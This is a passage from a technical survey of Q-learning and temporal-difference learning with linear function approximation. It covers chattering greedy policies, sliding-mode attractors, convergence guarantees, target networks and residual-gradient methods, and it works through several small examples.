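The updates push w towards zero from both sides, and with decreasing step sizes w converges there. However, w = 0 solves neither linear system. The greedy policy keeps switching, and the updates balance only on average. If p is the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent takes action 1, this balance requires p − 2(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3 and the agent earns 1/3 per step. An agent that settled on action 1 and explored at the same rate would earn 0.9 per step.

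Geoffrey Gordon observed this kind of chattering in 1996 with SARSA, a method whose target uses the value of the next action the agent takes instead of the maximum over actions. In his example, an agent chooses between two intermediate states that later lead to rewards of 2 and 1, but the model gives both states the same value. The estimates for the two choices therefore approach the same number, and small fluctuations determine which looks better. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with decreasing step sizes, the weights in this example settle at a point that depends on the run, while the policy may keep switching.

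A standard way to analyse learning rules treats many small updates as continuous motion, dw/dt = f(w), where f is the expected update. That fails here because f has no zero at the point where the weights settle. Gopalan and Thoppe replace the equation with a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point:

dw/dt ∈ h(w).

Inside a cone, h(w) contains only b_π − A_πw, while on a boundary it contains every weighted average of the directions in the neighbouring cones. In the one-state example, h(0) is the interval from −1.85 to 0.85, which includes zero, so w = 0 is an equilibrium of the inclusion.

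With two or more weights, the boundary is a line or a surface. If the updates on both sides point towards it, the weights reach it and slide along it. They slide because the components of the updates that cross the boundary cancel, while those along it remain. The motion stops where some average of the two directions is zero. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a point a sliding mode attractor. The weights converge there, but the greedy policy keeps alternating between the two cones.

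Their main example has two states, two actions and two weights, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. One of the two features is Q∗ itself, so w = (1, 0) represents the optimal values exactly. They ran Q-learning three times, using a small store of past transitions and computing targets from a periodically updated copy of the weights. All three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to Q∗, another to a suboptimal policy, and the third ended up switching between two other suboptimal policies.

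The inclusion accounts for all three. Two of its four cones contain their own landmarks, one for the optimal policy and one for a suboptimal policy. A sliding mode attractor lies on the boundary between the other two cones. Another boundary contains an unstable equilibrium, but sampling noise eventually pushes the weights away from it. Which of the three attractors a run reaches depends on chance. This analysis idealises the stored transitions by assuming that states come from the stationary distribution of the current ε-greedy policy.

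In a second example, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the inclusion has one attractor, so every run ends in the same place. The corresponding greedy policy is the worst of the four deterministic policies.

If the approximator can represent Q∗, one fixed point is optimal, but there may be other fixed points or sliding modes. A table rules these out, even with ε-greedy sampling. The expected update still jumps at every boundary, but Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the largest error relative to Q∗ shrinks on both sides of each jump, so the weights can settle only at Q∗.

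### How the exploration rate changes the solutions

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) varies the exploration rate in two one-state problems, each with two actions and γ = 0.99. In both, ε is the total probability of choosing the non-greedy action.

The first problem has features 0.45 and 0.79 and rewards 0.5 and −0.78, and both the data and the target follow the ε-greedy policy. A_π is always positive, so the sign of each candidate solution is the sign of

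0.45 · 0.5 · p − 0.79 · 0.78 · (1 − p),

where p is the probability of action 1. The expression is positive when p exceeds about 0.73. A positive w makes action 2 greedy and p = ε, so a positive solution exists only for ε above 0.73. A negative w makes action 1 greedy and p = 1 − ε, so a negative solution exists only for ε above 0.27. There is therefore no solution below 0.27, one between 0.27 and 0.73, and two above that. These rewards come from the appendix. The main text prints the second reward as 0.48, which would leave exactly one solution at every exploration rate.

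With little exploration, each policy produces data that make the other look better, and w chatters around zero as in the previous example. More exploration makes the two policies' sampling distributions more alike. At moderate exploration rates, the remaining solution is the optimal policy, though an agent that explores that much often takes the wrong action.

In the second problem, the data are ε-greedy and the target takes the maximum. The features are 0.5 and 1, and both rewards are negative. The main text gives −0.1 and −0.78 and describes the first as the smaller, which is impossible. The appendix shows that the effect requires action 2 to have the higher reward, so the calculation here uses −0.78 for action 1 and −0.1 for action 2. The systems for the two greedy policies then have

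A₁ = 0.0025 + 0.5025ε and A₂ = 0.01 − 0.255ε.

With negative rewards, the candidate for greedy action 1 is negative because A₁ is always positive. This candidate lies in its own cone and is stable, but it belongs to the worse policy. The candidate for greedy action 2, the optimal policy, must be positive to lie in its own cone, which requires A₂ to be negative. This happens when ε exceeds about 0.04 (about 0.1 in the main text), but a negative A₂ also makes the solution unstable.

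At ε = 0.1, the two solutions are w = −6.8 and w = 8.3. Q-learning converges to −6.8 from any start below 8.3. Raising the exploration rate has added an optimal solution, but Q-learning cannot settle at it because exploration adds updates at action 1, which are destabilising for positive w. Policy evaluation with off-policy data can fail for the same reason.

### What the convergence results guarantee

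In SARSA with an ε-greedy policy, the data and the target follow the same policy, so every A_π is positive definite by the on-policy argument. When w is large, the rewards hardly matter, and the update −A_πw points inward in every cone. Gordon used this property to prove that the weights of linear SARSA enter a bounded region, but, as Young and Sutton observe, his result gives little information about the quality of the policies there. Positive definiteness also makes every landmark that lies inside its own cone a stable fixed point, whether its policy is good or bad. For Q-learning, A_π need not be positive definite, because the target follows the greedy policy while the data include exploration.

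Proofs that a fixed point exists replace the sudden switch between actions with a gradual one. De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration may have no fixed point, but that one exists if a smooth exploratory policy both generates the data and chooses the next action in the target. Such proofs use Brouwer's theorem, which states that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. The theorem doesn't establish how many fixed points there are or how good they are. In the one-state example with rewards 1 and −1, a steep but smooth policy would have a fixed point close to w = 0, where the agent takes action 1 about two thirds of the time. Smoothing thus replaces the switching with a stable random mixture of actions that earns almost the same average reward.

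Meyn in 2024, and Liu and others in 2025, obtained results for Q-learning itself, with the maximum in the target. Their "tamed Gibbs" policy mixes a small amount ε of fixed random exploration with action probabilities that favour the higher estimates. In Mehta and Meyn's slightly different version, these probabilities are proportional to

exp( κ Q_w(s, a) / √(1 + ‖w‖²) ).

A large κ makes the policy nearly greedy. Dividing by the size of the weights keeps the policy from becoming more abrupt as they grow. If ε is small enough and κ large enough, the weights remain bounded in the long run and the projected equation has at least one solution. Mehta and Meyn prove that a single weight also converges. Two weights may cycle forever, and three or more may behave in more complicated ways.

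The policy can still be poor. In the original one-state problem, with rewards 1 and 0, learning with a tamed Gibbs policy with κ = 20 and negligible ε settles at w ≈ 0.09, where the policy takes the action with reward 1 about 15 per cent of the time.

Mehta and Meyn also give an example in which the model can represent Q∗ but the projected equation has two stable solutions. The example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and uses costs in place of rewards. The first feature is Q∗ itself. The second is the Q-function of a different problem, whose costs match the true ones for every action that its own optimal policy takes but differ for the other actions. If the weights are (0, 1), the agent follows that policy, and the Bellman error is zero for every state-action pair it visits without exploring. Only exploratory actions could produce a nonzero error, and at an exploration rate of one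 in a thousand they are too rare to move the solution far from (0, 1). It stays at about (0.008, 0.994).

From the first state, the inferior policy has an expected discounted cost of 6.56, against 2.92 for the optimal one. In 500 runs from one starting point, chosen to make the outcome uncertain, roughly half ended near each solution. When actions were purely random, Q∗ was the only solution in this example, and the weights converged to it from every starting point. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this success. They suggest making several runs and keeping the weights whose policy performs best. Minimising the Bellman error does not remove the problem, since that objective has two local minima in the same example.

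Other results keep the sampling distribution fixed and impose conditions on all the A_π at once. Lim and Lee require that in every row of −A_π the diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Q-learning then converges with probability 1 to the unique solution. Tables and some linear models satisfy this condition, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. A penalty that pulls the weights towards zero can enforce it, but also changes the equation being solved.

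*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) derives a less restrictive condition. Lee and Lim show that one expected update multiplies the difference between any two weight vectors by an average of the matrices I − αA_π. The average depends on the weights, so learning resembles a system that switches between matrices. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the projected equation has exactly one solution, and the expected updates converge to it exponentially fast.

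This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it accounts for sequences of updates that never occur in learning. Lee and Lim give a one-weight example in which an update multiplies positive weights by 0.397 and negative weights by −1.304. Multiplying by −1.304 repeatedly would make the weight diverge. But a negative weight becomes positive after one update, and every later update multiplies it by 0.397, so learning always converges.

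Both conditions hold in the original one-state problem. A_π is 1 for positive w and 1.75 for negative w, and for any step size α below 1, the factors 1 − α and 1 − 1.75α lie between −1 and 1. The theorems therefore guarantee convergence to a unique solution, w = 0.5, but the policy at that solution is the worst one. Adding a penalty would shrink w without making it negative, so the policy would not change.

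Carvalho and colleagues give a stronger kind of guarantee, a bound on the error relative to Q∗. They apply T several times before projecting. Each application reduces the largest error by a factor of γ, so enough applications outweigh any increase the projection can cause. The combined operator then has a unique fixed point, which approaches the best fit to Q∗ as the number of applications n grows. Computing the target requires trying every sequence of actions over n steps, so the method needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment. In their runs on Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's chain and a version of Baird's example, n = 4 was enough for convergence to the correct values. On the one-state problem, two applications give w = 0.71, and the limit as n grows is 0.8. The resulting action values are closer to Q∗ than those at w = 0.5, but the agent still takes the action that gives no reward.

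A guarantee about the policy has to bound the largest error in Q_w, so that no action's estimated value is far above its true value. Suppose every entry of Q_w is within δ of Q∗. The greedy action can then be at most 2δ worse than the best action, since its estimate may be too high by δ and the best action's estimate too low by δ. The agent loses at most that much at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

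Models that average their targets within fixed groups provide such a bound when the sampling distribution is fixed. Mehta and Meyn note that work from the 1990s proved convergence of Q-learning with grouped states, and that recent papers bound the performance of the resulting policy. The previous section put the largest error of such a model at e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest difference between true values within a group, so the policy loses at most

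2e / (1 − γ)².

The factor in front of e is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is useful only if the groups contain pairs with very similar values. Young and Sutton's examples also use grouping, but their groups combine states whose true values differ by as much as 3, more than the difference in return between the two paths.

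## Target networks: what they stabilise and what they leave unchanged

In the methods described so far, every change to the weights also changes the targets. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network in 2015, avoid this by computing bootstrapped targets from a target network, a delayed copy w̄ of the weights w being trained. Practitioners regard the delay as an important stabiliser. It can make a diverging method converge, and sometimes makes a converging one diverge, but it doesn't change the points at which learning can stop.

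### Freezing the target

The algorithm uses the loss L(w, w̄), with separate weights for the prediction and the target, and repeats three steps:

1. Set w̄ = w.
2. Hold w̄ fixed and take N gradient steps on L(w, w̄) with respect to w.
3. Go back to step 1.

While w̄ is fixed the targets are fixed numbers, so step 2 is ordinary regression. Copying all the weights at once, as DQN does, is called a hard update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method also from 2015, uses soft updates. After each step on w, it moves the copy a small fraction β of the way towards w:

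w̄ ← (1 − β)w̄ + βw.

Learning reaches a fixed point when neither w nor w̄ changes. Under both rules, this requires w̄ = w. The gradient step on w must also be zero, so ∇_w L(w, w̄) = 0 at w̄ = w, which is the original stopping condition g_semi(w) = 0. A target network therefore leaves the set of fixed points unchanged. The argument applies equally to linear models, neural networks and targets with a maximum over actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly describes target networks as stabilising the trajectory of the updates without changing its endpoint.

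### From a single step to a complete fit

For a linear model that evaluates a fixed policy, one can calculate the effect of the delay exactly. Split the matrix A into two parts:

A = C − G, with C = ΦᵀDΦ and G = γΦᵀDPΦ.

C measures how the predictions respond to the weights, and G how the targets respond. With frozen targets, the expected step is

w ← w + α(b + Gw̄ − Cw).

This moves w towards the complete fit to the current targets, F(w̄) = C⁻¹(b + Gw̄), and each step multiplies the remaining distance by I − αC. Since w starts at w̄, the weights after N steps are

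w_{new} = F(w̄) + (I − αC)ᴺ [ w̄ − F(w̄) ].

With N = 1 this reduces to w̄ + α(b − Aw̄), the plain semi-gradient update. If α is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C, the second term goes to zero as N grows, leaving F(w̄), and the method becomes fitted value iteration. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for Q-learning, where each greedy policy has its own G.

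The two extremes have different stability conditions:

- Plain TD with small steps is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part.
- Fitted value iteration is stable if every eigenvalue of M = C⁻¹G has an absolute value below 1. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius of M.

Both conditions hold on the policy's own data, because A is positive definite and the projected Bellman operator is a contraction. On the two-state cycle, for example, A is 0.7 and M is 0.72. With off-policy data, either condition can hold without the other.

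### Baird's example, where the delay helps

In Baird's example, plain TD diverges even though the model can represent the true values, which are all zero. The model has more weights than states, so C has no inverse, but we can track the estimates directly. Let U again be the common estimate for the six upper states and L the estimate for state 7. Initially, U = 3 and L = 12, with γ = 0.99.

Every state leads to state 7, so with a frozen copy all seven states have the same target, 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The upper estimates start far below this target, and raising them also raises L through the shared weight w₈. L starts almost exactly at its target, but with α = 0.01 it climbs to about 17.8 after 118 expected steps. Updates at state 7 then slowly bring it back, and after 2,000 steps it is at 11.9.

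Plain TD never completes this correction, because each rise in L immediately raises the targets of all the other states. With a target network, the temporary rise does harm only if the agent copies the weights before the rise has faded. For this step size, the expected updates converge if N is at least 77 and diverge otherwise. If the fit is nearly complete before each copy, each copy multiplies L by about 0.99, as in tabular value iteration.

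*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) reports the same contrast in simulations of Baird's example with soft updates. Its methods converged for both policy evaluation and Q-learning, while the standard methods diverged, even with a mild penalty on large weights.

### Where the delay does harm

Lee and Lim give an example with one weight in which plain TD converges and fitted value iteration does not. Both states lead to state 2, as in the familiar two-state chain, but all rewards are zero and the features are 1 and −10. State 1 makes up 99 per cent of the data, and γ = 0.9, so C = 1.99, G = −8.01 and A = C − G = 10. With α = 0.1, plain TD reaches the correct weight, zero, in one expected step. Each complete fit multiplies the weight by G/C ≈ −4.03.

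By the formula for N steps, taking two steps per copy multiplies the weight by −0.80, so learning still converges. Taking three multiplies it by −1.44, so the delay makes a convergent method diverge.

To find the reason, rewrite the expected step with frozen targets, apart from α, as

b + Gw̄ − Cw = (b − Aw) − G(w − w̄).

The first part is the plain TD update, and the second depends on how far w has moved since the last copy. When G is positive, the second part pulls w back towards w̄, but in this example G is negative, so it pushes w further away. When w is positive, state 1 has the estimate w and the target −9w. If the target is computed from the current w, it rises as w falls, because the estimate for state 2 has the opposite sign, and the estimate and target for state 1 meet at zero. A frozen target stays at −9w̄ as w falls, so the regression overshoots zero.

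Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, describe target networks as an implicit regulariser, or hidden penalty, that is inflexible and non-convex. The equation above shows this inflexibility for linear models. The transitions, features and discount factor determine the strength and even the direction of the penalty's pull, and the user can choose only how often to refresh the target network.

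Lee and Lim's companion example, in which plain TD diverges and fitted value iteration converges, is weaker evidence. Its single state has a feature of 10 and leads back to itself, so C = 100 and A = 10. Their step size of 0.5 multiplies the weight by −4 at each update, but plain TD would converge with any step size below 0.2. Gradient steps towards a frozen target would need a step size below 0.02. Plain TD can use larger steps here because its live target moves in the same direction as the estimate, which makes each correction smaller.

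Lim and Lee give two examples showing that whether Q-learning or complete fitting is safer depends on the problem. Neither example depends on a badly chosen step size, and each has two states, two actions and two weights. In the first, Q-learning converges to the unique solution of the projected equation, at about (−0.67, −1.76), but repeated complete fitting moves away from that point because the fitted map has a spectral radius of about 1.08 there. In the second, complete fitting converges to about (−1.26, 0.89), but the matrix A for the greedy policy there has an eigenvalue without a positive real part, and Q-learning does not converge to the solution.

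### A delay that only slows the divergence

The original two-state chain, with features 1 and 2, rewards 1 and 0 and equal sampling, has C = 2.5 and G = 3γ. A complete fit gives

w = (1 + 6γw̄)/5.

At γ = 0.8, every N leads to the same poor solution as plain TD, w = 5, if the steps are small enough.

At γ = 0.9, plain TD moves away from its fixed point at w = −2.5. Fitting each frozen target completely before the next copy also moves away from it, multiplying the distance by 1.08 per copy. With α = 0.1 and N updates between copies, the factor per copy is 1.08 − 0.08 × 0.75ᴺ.

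| Steps per copy (N) | Growth factor per copy | Growth over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.020 | 400 million |
| 5 | 1.061 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 1.080 | 46 |
| 100 | 1.080 | 2.2 |

With 100 steps per copy, the distance from the fixed point only doubles over 1,000 steps. Between copies, w settles close to a complete fit and appears stable, but each new copy starts from a slightly larger error. In a short experiment, one could easily miss the divergence or conclude that the target network had eliminated it.

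No value of N helps, because the factor exceeds 1 whenever A is negative and the step size is small enough for the regression itself to converge. Soft updates fail too. They change the pair (w, w̄) by a linear map with two growth factors, λ₁ and λ₂, which satisfy

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) = αβA.

If A is negative, one of the factors must be greater than 1, whatever the value of β.

Asadi and colleagues explain the divergence through two opposing forces. The "optimization force" comes from the trained weights' effect on the predictions, and the "target force" comes from the frozen weights' effect on the targets. The optimisation force is always stronger at state 2, but the target force is stronger at state 1 when γ is above 0.5, because the next state's feature is twice as large.

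They also let the episode end with probability ε after each visit to state 2. With equal sampling and zero rewards, a complete fit then multiplies the weight by γ(6 − 4ε)/5. At γ = 0.9, this factor is below 1 if ε is more than 1/9. Ending episodes more often weakens the target force at state 2, which then offsets the excess at state 1. Reducing state 1's share of the data has a similar effect. Both remedies change the balance between C and G, which no copying schedule can do.

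### Moving the fixed point with a penalty

Another remedy is to penalise large weights, as ridge regression does. This subtracts ηw from the expected update, where η is a positive number, so the stopping condition becomes

(A + ηI)w = b.

On the chain at γ = 0.9, the solution is w = 0.5/(η − 0.2).

| η | Solution w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Value error relative to the best | Expected update |
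|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 and −5 | 6.8 | Moves away from w |
| 0.1 | −5 | −5 and −10 | 13.0 | Moves away from w |
| 0.2 | None | – | – | Always upward |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 and 10 | 12.0 | Returns to w |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.63 and 1.25 | 1.5 | Returns to w |
| 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1 | Returns to w |

Subtracting 0.3w makes learning converge, with or without a target network, but to estimates of 5 and 10 when the true values are 1 and 0. Leaving w at zero would give a value error 1.12 times the best, and the penalised solution improves on that only if η is above 1.45. A smaller penalty can even make the fixed point worse, because it moves A + η towards zero before making it safely positive.

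In *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite Manek and Kolter's 2022 result that a regularised solution can have larger errors than weights left at zero. Zhang and colleagues computed the regularised solutions for Kolter's two-state example, where the error grows without bound as state 1's share of the data approaches about 0.71. The error still spiked with η = 0.01 but stayed bounded with η = 0.02 or 0.03.

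Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for soft updates combined with a penalty and two limits on the size of the weights. The weights w change much faster than their copy w̄, so they follow the solution of a penalised regression. The penalty makes this solution change by less than w̄ does, so w and w̄ both converge, with probability 1, to the solution of (A + ηI)w = b. The limits are mainly needed for the proof and are normally too large to have any effect.

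The theorem requires the features to be small relative to the square root of η. With the chain's numbers, that condition would hold only for η above about 2.0, where the solution is at most 0.27 and close to the best fit. The theorem therefore does not cover η = 0.3, where learning also converges, but to a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues note that scaling the features down can satisfy the condition, but this also strengthens the penalty. Halving every feature doubles the weights needed for the same estimates, so the same η penalises those estimates four times as heavily.

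For policy evaluation, a large enough penalty would guarantee convergence without a target network. Zhang and colleagues have a stronger reason to use one in Q-learning, where changes in w alter the greedy policy and hence A. With w̄ frozen, the derivative of the expected update with respect to w is −(C + ηI), which is always stabilising, whichever action is greedy. Their Q-learning theorem lets the agent change its behaviour as it learns, provided the action probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. The data-collecting policy need not resemble the greedy policy in the target. However, the theorem also limits the size of the features, and this limit becomes stricter as the permitted range of the weights grows.

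Earlier work left open whether a target network could guarantee convergence without a penalty. The unpenalised chain at γ = 0.9 shows that, in general, it cannot.

A target network can itself also move the fixed point if w̄ is not a plain copy of w. Zhang and colleagues describe coupled Q-learning, a 2020 method in which w̄ moves towards x(s)x(s)ᵀw instead of w. At rest, w̄ equals Cw on average. For the chain at γ = 0.9 with features of 0.5 and 1, the trained weights settle at estimates of 0.62 and 1.23. Halving both features again changes the estimates to 0.24 and 0.48. Under the original projected equation, this scaling would leave the estimates unchanged because the weights can compensate for it. Zhang and colleagues note that the relation between the limits of coupled Q-learning and TD fixed points is unclear.

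### Proofs that keep the original fixed point

Other results keep the same stopping condition and establish when learning reaches it. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) studies periodic and averaged copies for linear policy evaluation. Asadi and colleagues explain that its analysis of periodic copying treats each block of gradient steps as an approximate solution of a regression problem. The errors accumulate from block to block, so the proof guarantees only that the weights end up near the TD fixed point.

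Asadi and colleagues remove this remaining error, allow any number of steps between copies, and extend the analysis beyond linear models and squared error to a family of models and losses. Their guarantees require the optimisation force to dominate the target force. Che and colleagues state that, in the linear case, this means a norm or the spectral radius of M must be below 1. On the chain, M is 1.2γ, so the condition fails once γ reaches 5/6.

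The same requirement limits a more ambitious result by Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023). In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, they treat learning with a target network as "partially fitted policy evaluation", which lies between single TD steps and complete fitting. They prove convergence for nonlinear models on off-policy data, under what they call mild regularity conditions and with a well-tuned update frequency. Che and colleagues point out that the linear version of Fellows, Smith and Whiteson's condition also fails on the chain for some sampling distributions. Tuning the frequency can help when complete fitting is stable and plain TD is not, as in Baird's example, but it cannot help when M has an eigenvalue above 1.

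Che and colleagues avoid the condition by giving a linear model more weights than there are distinct state–action pairs in the data, so that it can fit any set of targets exactly. If the data contain every pair, fitting the targets completely is equivalent to tabular value iteration, and neither the features nor the sampling distribution can make it diverge. The values then converge to the true ones, and any part of the initial weights that does not affect the values does not change.

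Neither a target network nor having enough weights prevents divergence on its own. The chain, which has too few weights, diverges even with a target network, and Baird's model diverges without one even though it has enough weights. In Che and colleagues' version of Baird's example, with γ = 0.95, the error under plain TD eventually grows by a factor of 1.12 per iteration. With a target network, it shrinks by 0.38% per iteration. Residual minimisation and a gradient-TD method also converge, but they shrink the error by only 0.0019% and 0.00045% per iteration.

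Their theorem requires enough steps between copies to the target network and gives a number that is sufficient. For Baird's example with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, that number is 2,192, but the expected updates converge with 77 or more. The sufficient number is therefore a poor guide to how often to copy in practice.

A model with more weights than state–action pairs also loses the saving in weights that motivated function approximation. The theory is more useful for a fixed dataset that covers a small part of a large problem, since a big network can easily have more weights than the dataset has distinct pairs. But a target may then depend on a next state–action pair that the data never update, so the model has to extrapolate. Che and colleagues write the features of each such pair as a combination of the features in the data. Convergence is guaranteed if the absolute values of the coefficients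 add up to at most 1, which prevents extrapolation from magnifying the estimates.

Complete trajectories satisfy this condition more easily because each next pair is also the start of the next transition. At the end of an episode, Che and colleagues add a transition from the final state to itself with zero reward. They use importance weights to correct for the behaviour policy's choice of actions, and scale the weights for each state–action pair to sum to 1. They don't need to correct for how often each state occurs. If a trajectory stops before the task has ended, the added transition is false and introduces an error.

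They tested the method on a grid of four connected rooms, with data from a random policy and a target policy chosen by a human player. Learning diverged with ordinary importance weights, but with scaled weights the mean squared Bellman error on the data fell to zero. Errors in the values could remain because the dataset covered only some of the state–action pairs. For Q-learning, they restrict the maximum to actions that appear in the data. If the episodes are complete, learning then reaches the optimal values of the problem as the dataset represents it.

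Lee analyses Q-learning with no penalty, no limits on the weights and no extra features. His conditions again use the joint spectral radius, the worst-case growth rate. Suppose this rate is below 1 for the fitted maps C⁻¹G_π, where G_π is G for policy π, and the step size is small enough for each regression to converge. Then Q-learning converges to the exact solution of the projected equation for every sufficiently large N. With soft updates, it does so for every sufficiently small positive β.

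If the rate is below 1 for plain Q-learning instead, N = 1 converges, and so do values of β close to 1 if the agent updates w before it averages. A value of N between the extremes can fail Lee's test even when both extremes pass, or pass when both fail. As with Lee and Lim's condition, failing the test does not prove divergence. These results concern expected updates, but Lee notes that standard stochastic-approximation arguments can extend them to sampled data.

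Even when the updates converge exactly, they converge to a projected solution. The one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0, γ = 0.5 and features 1 and 2 satisfies Lee's conditions. Each complete fit changes a positive weight w̄ to (1 + 3w̄)/5 and a negative one to (1 + 1.5w̄)/5, so the weight converges from any start to w = 0.5, the same solution as before. The greedy policy for this solution always takes the action with no reward.

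### Learning without a target network

When plain learning is already stable, a delay only slows it down. Lee's rates for a table show how much. If every entry receives an update at each step, the worst-case error shrinks per copy by a factor of

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᴺ.

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 690 updates when N = 1, 1,060 when N = 10 and 6,900 when N = 100. A larger N reduces the error more per copy, but each copy requires more updates, and most of them refine a fit to outdated targets.

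Gallici, Fellows and Ellis (2024) argue in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that delayed targets also harm sample efficiency in deep networks, meaning how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. They add that the large replay buffers used with these targets take up memory and make the methods more work to implement. Their method, PQN, uses neither delayed targets nor a replay buffer. It stabilises the network with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside each layer to a standard range, and collects fresh data from many copies of the environment in parallel.

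CrossQ (Bhatt et al., 2024) removes the target network from an actor-critic algorithm and uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages over a batch of data. It passes the current and next state–action pairs through the network together, so the same averages apply to predictions and targets.

Piché and colleagues compute targets from the current estimates and use the delayed copy instead to penalise the difference between its estimates and the current ones. This penalty is convex in the estimates, and the user can tune it directly. They report better sample efficiency and performance than with target networks.

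For a linear model, their penalty adds −κC(w − w̄) to the plain TD update, where κ sets its strength. Since C is positive definite, the penalty always pulls w back towards the copy w̄, which the hidden term −G(w − w̄) does not always do. The penalty is zero when w = w̄, so it doesn't move the fixed points. On the chain at γ = 0.9, w still diverges. With κ = 1, fitting w completely between copies multiplies its distance from the fixed point by 2.5/2.3, or about 1.09, each time.

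Unlike a target network, normalisation changes the functions that the network can represent and the directions in which an update can move them. The fixed points of methods such as PQN and CrossQ can therefore differ from those of the same network without normalisation, even though these methods still use the semi-gradient.

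## Differentiating through the target, and other losses

Another remedy is to remove the stop-gradient, so the update follows the derivative of the whole loss. Baird (1995) proposed this as the residual-gradient method in *Residual Algorithms*. Its expected update is α g_full(w), which points downhill on half the mean squared Bellman error. With small enough steps, the loss keeps falling until the gradient is zero, so the weights cannot cycle as they can under the semi-gradient. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the method converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear model.

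The two-state chain with features 1 and 2, rewards 1 and 0 and equal sampling has a single minimum for every discount factor:

w = (1 − 2γ) / [ (1 − 2γ)² + (2 − 2γ)² ].

| γ | Semi-gradient fixed point | Value error relative to the best | Full-gradient solution | Value error relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.0 | −1.15 | 3.5 |
| 5/6 | None | – | −1.2 | 3.6 |
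| 0.9 | −2.5 (unstable) | 6.8 | −1.18 | 3.6 |

On this chain, the full gradient's value error never exceeds 3.7 times the smallest achievable error, while the semi-gradient's grows without limit as γ approaches 5/6. Scherrer uses the chain as an example that favors the full gradient, and concludes from a plot that the full gradient has the smaller error at every discount factor. The formulas give one exception, around γ = 0.65, where the semi-gradient solution is very slightly better.

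Neither method does well here. Leaving w at 0 gives a ratio of 1.12, so for any γ above 0.5 the full gradient gives worse estimates than not learning.

The full gradient is also slow. If a single state leads back to itself and its estimate is too high by e, the Bellman error is −(1 − γ)e. A semi-gradient step reduces e by α(1 − γ)e, but a full-gradient step reduces it by only α(1 − γ)²e, because lowering the estimate lowers the target almost as much. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 690 semi-gradient updates or 69,000 full-gradient updates.

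Baird also proposed "residual algorithms", which mix the two updates. One way to write the mixture is

B_w(s) { ∇V_w(s) − ηγ E[ ∇V_w(s′) | s ] },

where η = 0 gives the semi-gradient and η = 1 the full gradient. On the chain at γ = 0.9, learning converges if η is above 0.37, but η also moves the fixed point. It is at w = 8.75 for η = 0.4, close to the best fit of 0.2 for η = 0.54, and at −1.18 for η = 1. Choosing η well would require knowing the true values.

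The descent guarantee also assumes a fixed sampling distribution d. If the agent collects data with its current greedy policy, d changes during learning, and a step that lowers the loss under the old distribution may raise it under the new one.

### One next state is not enough

An unbiased sample of the full gradient generally needs two independent next states, but ordinary experience supplies only one. A simple shortcut is to use the same next state in both the Bellman error and the factor containing ∇V_w(s′). This is gradient descent on the squared TD error, δ², whose average is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. Minimizing this sum therefore trades some Bellman error for next-state values that are closer together.

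Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with an example called the A-split. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The step out of A has no reward, and there is no discounting, so the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learner can represent these values exactly because it has a separate table entry for each state.

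Write a, b and c for the three entries. The squared TD errors in an average episode add up to

½(b − a)² + ½(c − a)² + ½(1 − b)² + ½c².

Setting the derivatives to zero puts b halfway between a and 1, c halfway between a and 0, and a halfway between b and c, so a = 0.5, b = 0.75 and c = 0.25. Each of the four possible transitions then has a TD error of size 0.25, and the mean square is 1/16. With the true values, the steps out of B and C have no error, but the step out of A is off by 0.5 either way, so the mean square is 1/8, twice that of the wrong solution. Semi-gradient TD finds the true values because an update at A changes only A's entry.

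There are several ways to avoid the bias. A simulator that can return to s can draw a second, independent next state, and the learner can use one sample in each factor. In a deterministic environment, both samples would be the same, so one is enough. A third way is to estimate the variance and subtract it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2008 method by Antos and others that trains a second function u(s, a) to predict the value of the next state. The average squared gap between u and the observed next value, multiplied by γ², is the variance term when u is as accurate as possible. The learner therefore solves a minimax problem:

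min over Q, max over u, of E[ δ² ] − γ² E[ ( max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − u(s, a) )² ].

This gives consistent estimates of Q, at the price of a considerably heavier computation.

### Bellman errors that data cannot reveal

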